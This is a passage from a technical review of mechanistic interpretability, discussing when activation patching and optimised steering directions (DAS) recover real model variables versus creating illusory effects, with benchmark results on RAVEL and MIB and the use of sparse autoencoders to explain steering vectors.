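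The effect is only 20% because this vector has a length of about 0.45, whereas Makelov and colleagues define patching with vectors of length 1. At length 1, it has the full effect. But the connected part of the illusory direction $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$ points the same way, so it also has the full effect at length 1. At their reduced lengths, the illusory direction retains 40% of the effect and the faithful one 20%. The reply's conclusion that the test can't separate the two directions in this network is therefore correct, though not for the reason given. The GPT-2 result is less vulnerable to this problem because an MLP with 768 outputs leaves many more connected directions.

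Wu and colleagues also object that switching only 4% of answers amounts to finding nothing, since the model gets over 90% of these sentences right. They reproduced both results, with about 4% of answers switched in the MLP and 70% in the residual stream. They argue that the other measure, the share of the preference removed, can mislead, because a fall in the correct name's probability from 50.5% to 50.25% would count as removing half the preference. That is possible, but GPT-2 typically prefers the correct name by about 33 to 1. Removing 46.7% of that preference, measured in logits, leaves about 6 to 1, which is a substantial change even if the answer stays the same.

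Their criticism of the factual-recall experiment is stronger. Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on one pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. Such a direction may only produce the other prompt's answer, and probably wouldn't work for other facts.

The remaining disagreement is over whether the MLP contains two real signals about name position that normally cancel, with the patch changing only one of them. Makelov and colleagues can't rule this out, but they find it unlikely because the same argument would apply to nearly every MLP along the way, and because the effect also appears with random weights. Either way, replacing the whole MLP activation doesn't move the answer towards the other name, so the model doesn't normally get the position signal from this MLP, even if parts of it could supply one.

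### When a part has more effect than the whole

In GPT-2, even the good direction had a larger effect than the entire residual stream, 140.7% against 123.6%. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, explain how this can happen. Let $\Delta = x' - x$ be the difference between the two activations and $w$ the gradient of the output. To first order, patching along a unit vector $d$ changes the output by

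$$(d\cdot\Delta)(w\cdot d) = d^\top M d, \qquad M = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(w\Delta^\top + \Delta w^\top\big)$$

Over any complete set of perpendicular directions, these effects add up to $w\cdot\Delta$, the first-order effect of patching the whole activation. One direction can therefore have a larger effect than the whole activation only if the others together move the output the opposite way. The largest possible effect is the largest eigenvalue of $M$, averaged over pairs of prompts. In the two-coordinate example, $w = (0, 1)$ and $\Delta = (2, 0)$, so the eigenvalues are 1 and −1, one for each diagonal. They add up to zero, the effect of patching the whole activation.

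Losses that keep rewarding larger effects, such as the cross-entropy usually used for steering vectors, will favour the direction with the largest eigenvalue, whether or not it represents the concept more cleanly. On movie reviews with Qwen2.5-0.5B, DAS trained with cross-entropy found a direction in the last activation before the output that had three times the effect of replacing the entire review. Across six small models, the factor ranged from 2.0 to 4.8. When Tanyel and Ayvaz changed only the loss, training DAS to match the effect of replacing the whole input, DAS came close to that effect across fourteen models.

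This suggests that optimised directions would be more faithful if they were trained to match an effect the model itself produces, rather than to have the largest possible effect. Other methods don't use the model's output in training. *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (2025) argues that its method avoids the illusion because it searches for subspaces that vary independently, not ones with large effects.

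### How often training finds an unused route

In a real model we rarely know which route an intervention used. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, avoided this problem by adding hidden routes to four language models with up to 7 billion parameters. The routes were inactive on every test prompt but could change the answer if an intervention pushed activations outside their normal range. Liu and Chen could then switch the routes off to see which interventions had depended on them.

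On a task about choosing "he" or "she", DAS used the planted routes for most of its successes, and for 81–100% of them when the routes drove individual neurons outside their normal range. DAS therefore readily exploits such routes, but we can't infer how common they are naturally, because Liu and Chen made theirs easy to trigger. In GPT-2, a penalty for unusual activity in later layers reduced the share of successes that used the planted routes from nearly all to under 5%.

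In the unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions depended on neurons outside their normal range. In Qwen2.5-7B, about 30% of successes on a grammar task did, but only after Liu and Chen had prevented DAS from using the directions most likely to carry the real signal. These interventions were all in the residual stream, where Makelov and colleagues recommend looking, so the low rates don't contradict the MLP result. The rates could also be underestimates. The detector holds later neurons within their normal range and checks whether the answer stays the same, and it is much less reliable when each neuron's value is normal and only the combination is unusual.

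Checking whether the altered activation looks natural did not work as a substitute. On the pronoun task, interventions that succeeded through a planted route were, if anything, closer to natural activations than the others were.

Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins* that later layers gradually make artificial activations behave more like natural ones. In Llama 3 8B Instruct, steering the activation at a single token into the region typical of refusals was enough to make the model refuse a harmless request. An optimised vector might therefore artificially start a process that the model then completes in its usual way.

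### Can training find a real variable?

The best evidence that optimisation can recover something the model uses comes from tests that predict exactly how the answer should change. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, gives an example from addition. The model computes 17 + 25, where the ones digits produce a carry, and the experimenter patches in the carry value from 30 + 47, which has no carry. If the patched directions represent only the carry, the answer should change from 42 to 32. A direction that copies the other prompt's answer would give 77 instead and fail the test.

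The benchmark also includes RAVEL's questions about cities. Half ask about the attribute the patch should change, and half ask about one it should leave alone. Swapping the whole activation therefore scores only about 50%.

Mueller and colleagues compared DAS with methods that choose from fixed sets of directions (individual neurons, principal components and SAE features). For each set, they trained a mask by gradient descent to pick the best combination. This is relevant to the AxBench dispute because the SAE features were selected for their effects rather than their labels. The table shows accuracy on RAVEL with Llama-3.1-8B, averaged over layers, with the best layer in brackets.

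| Method | Continent | Country | Language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole activation | 53% (62%) | 47% (53%) | 47% (57%) |
| Principal components | 62% (74%) | 48% (54%) | 53% (57%) |
| SAE features | 64% (72%) | 50% (57%) | 55% (57%) |
| Neurons | 68% (80%) | 53% (59%) | 58% (64%) |
| DAS | 75% (83%) | 58% (64%) | 63% (70%) |
| DAS with a tanh layer, late 2025 | 84% (89%) | 70% (79%) | 72% (79%) |

SAE features did slightly worse than neurons, and DAS beat both. The pattern was similar on Gemma-2-2B, where DAS averaged 57% for countries and SAE features 49%. The gap was wider on multiple-choice questions, where DAS averaged 77% on Gemma and SAE features 51% for the variable that holds the answer's position in the list. Better selection therefore doesn't remove the whole gap, at least for variables that researchers define in advance.

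DAS also failed on the carry, averaging 31% on Gemma, no better than chance, and 54% on Llama. Perhaps neither model computes a carry in this form. A method that can create any variable might still have succeeded, so the failures are mildly reassuring. They suggest that training on the output can't easily produce a good score when the variable isn't there.

More flexible methods may lose this protection. Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, report the improved version of DAS in the last row, which passes features through a nonlinear function during training. They warn that a sufficiently expressive method could learn the variable itself instead of finding it in the model. A second version, with an additional small network and so more capacity to learn the variable, scored about the same on RAVEL, which is some evidence that the gain doesn't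 come from flexibility.

Results from 2026 make the comparison less clear. *From Directions to Regions* (2026) describes a method that learns its components without using the output, then trains a mask to choose among them. It consistently beat the other unsupervised methods on RAVEL and multiple-choice questions and often came close to the supervised ones. Some of the SAEs' disadvantage may therefore come from how they divide up activations, not from the lack of output training. The method in *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (2026) did no better than a random subspace on RAVEL at any layer. The original comparison did not include a random subspace, so it is hard to tell how much of each RAVEL score reflects finding the right directions.

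### Explaining an optimised vector with an SAE

If an optimised vector does recover something the model uses, an SAE might be able to show what it is. *Can sparse autoencoders be used to decompose and interpret steering vectors?* (Mayne, Yang and Mahdi, 2024) found two reasons why this can't be done by feeding the vector to the SAE's encoder and seeing which features activate. The paper studied a difference-of-means vector for corrigibility, or willingness to accept correction, in Gemma-2-2B, but both reasons should apply to optimised vectors too.

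The encoder is trained on activations, not steering vectors. A steering vector has a much smaller norm, so the encoder's bias can outweigh it. When Mayne and colleagues encoded their steering vector and a vector of zeros, four of the five most active features were the same. The top feature had an activation of 95.04 for the steering vector and 89.06 for the zeros. Scaling the vector up doesn't solve this, because the encoder's bias compensates for a large component that real activations contain whatever the text. Subtracting one average activation from another to make the steering vector removes that component, but the encoder still applies the bias.

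The second obstacle is that SAE features can't have negative activations, while a steering vector may work by suppressing a feature. Of the features that were active on the training prompts, 51.2% were more active on the prompts *without* the behaviour. The encoder can also represent suppression of one feature as promotion of another. Feature 14004 was active mainly on prompts without the behaviour, so the vector pointed away from it. Feature 3517 points in nearly the opposite direction to feature 14004 (cosine similarity −0.82), so the encoder gave feature 3517 a positive activation even though it rarely fired on either set of prompts.

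Mayne and colleagues discuss three alternatives. Two keep the SAE's decoder directions but find the coefficients by a separate optimisation. This avoids the encoder's bias but may not solve the problem with negative values. The third encodes the positive and negative examples separately and then subtracts, so the differences can be negative. FGAA, described earlier, builds its steering targets from such differences.

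An optimised vector has no such pairs of activations behind it, but we could encode ordinary activations with and without the vector. For a ReLU SAE feature with encoder direction $w_i$ that is active both times, the bias cancels:

$$z_i(x + \alpha v) - z_i(x) = \alpha\,w_i\cdot v$$

The result can be negative, and it depends on the context because features that are inactive both times show no change. SAE-TS instead measures how steering changes the features that are active in the generated text. This explains the vector's effects but not its composition.

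An SAE's failure to explain an optimised vector may also be informative. In the two-coordinate example, an SAE would never learn the dormant direction, because activations don't vary along it. If even a large dictionary can't reproduce an optimised vector, the vector may point where the model's activations never go, or the failure may be ordinary reconstruction error.

### Telling recovery from creation

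If the model uses a direction to represent something, its activations should vary along that direction in ordinary text, by amounts comparable to the steering strength. The dormant direction would fail this test, but the diagonal would pass because of its disconnected half, so we need to measure variation along the part that can affect the output. In GPT-2's MLP, the disconnected part of the trained direction distinguished the two name orders much better than the connected part did. In the residual stream, the trained direction separated them clearly, and the name-copying heads could use nearly all of it.

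**Ablation.** Removing a direction that the model relies on should weaken the behaviour when no one is steering. For the reasoning vectors, the test would be to remove the "checking" direction from a model that normally checks its work and count how often it still does. But an effect doesn't prove that the model uses the direction. In the table of interventions, ablating the diagonal changes the output by 0.5 although the model never uses it, because removing the component along $v$ also disturbs the dormant coordinate. Ablating only the connected part avoids this in the example. A missing effect isn't conclusive either, since other parts of the model sometimes take over.

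A vector that fails on new prompts has probably learned something specific to its training examples. Success on new prompts is only limited evidence that the vector has recovered an existing cause. GPT-2's illusory direction worked on sentences with names and templates absent from the direction's training examples, because the same dormant route was available in all of them.

Agreement between repeated runs of one method is weak evidence that it has recovered a cause, since every run in the two-coordinate example would find the same diagonal. Disagreement isn't decisive either. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* compares difference-of-means vectors from seven types of prompt and finds that they point in different directions but steer about equally well. Agreement between methods with different objectives is stronger evidence. Makelov and colleagues computed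 the direction to which the name-copying heads' attention was most sensitive, without training on the model's answers. Its cosine similarity with the trained residual-stream direction was 0.78, compared with about 0.03 for random directions.
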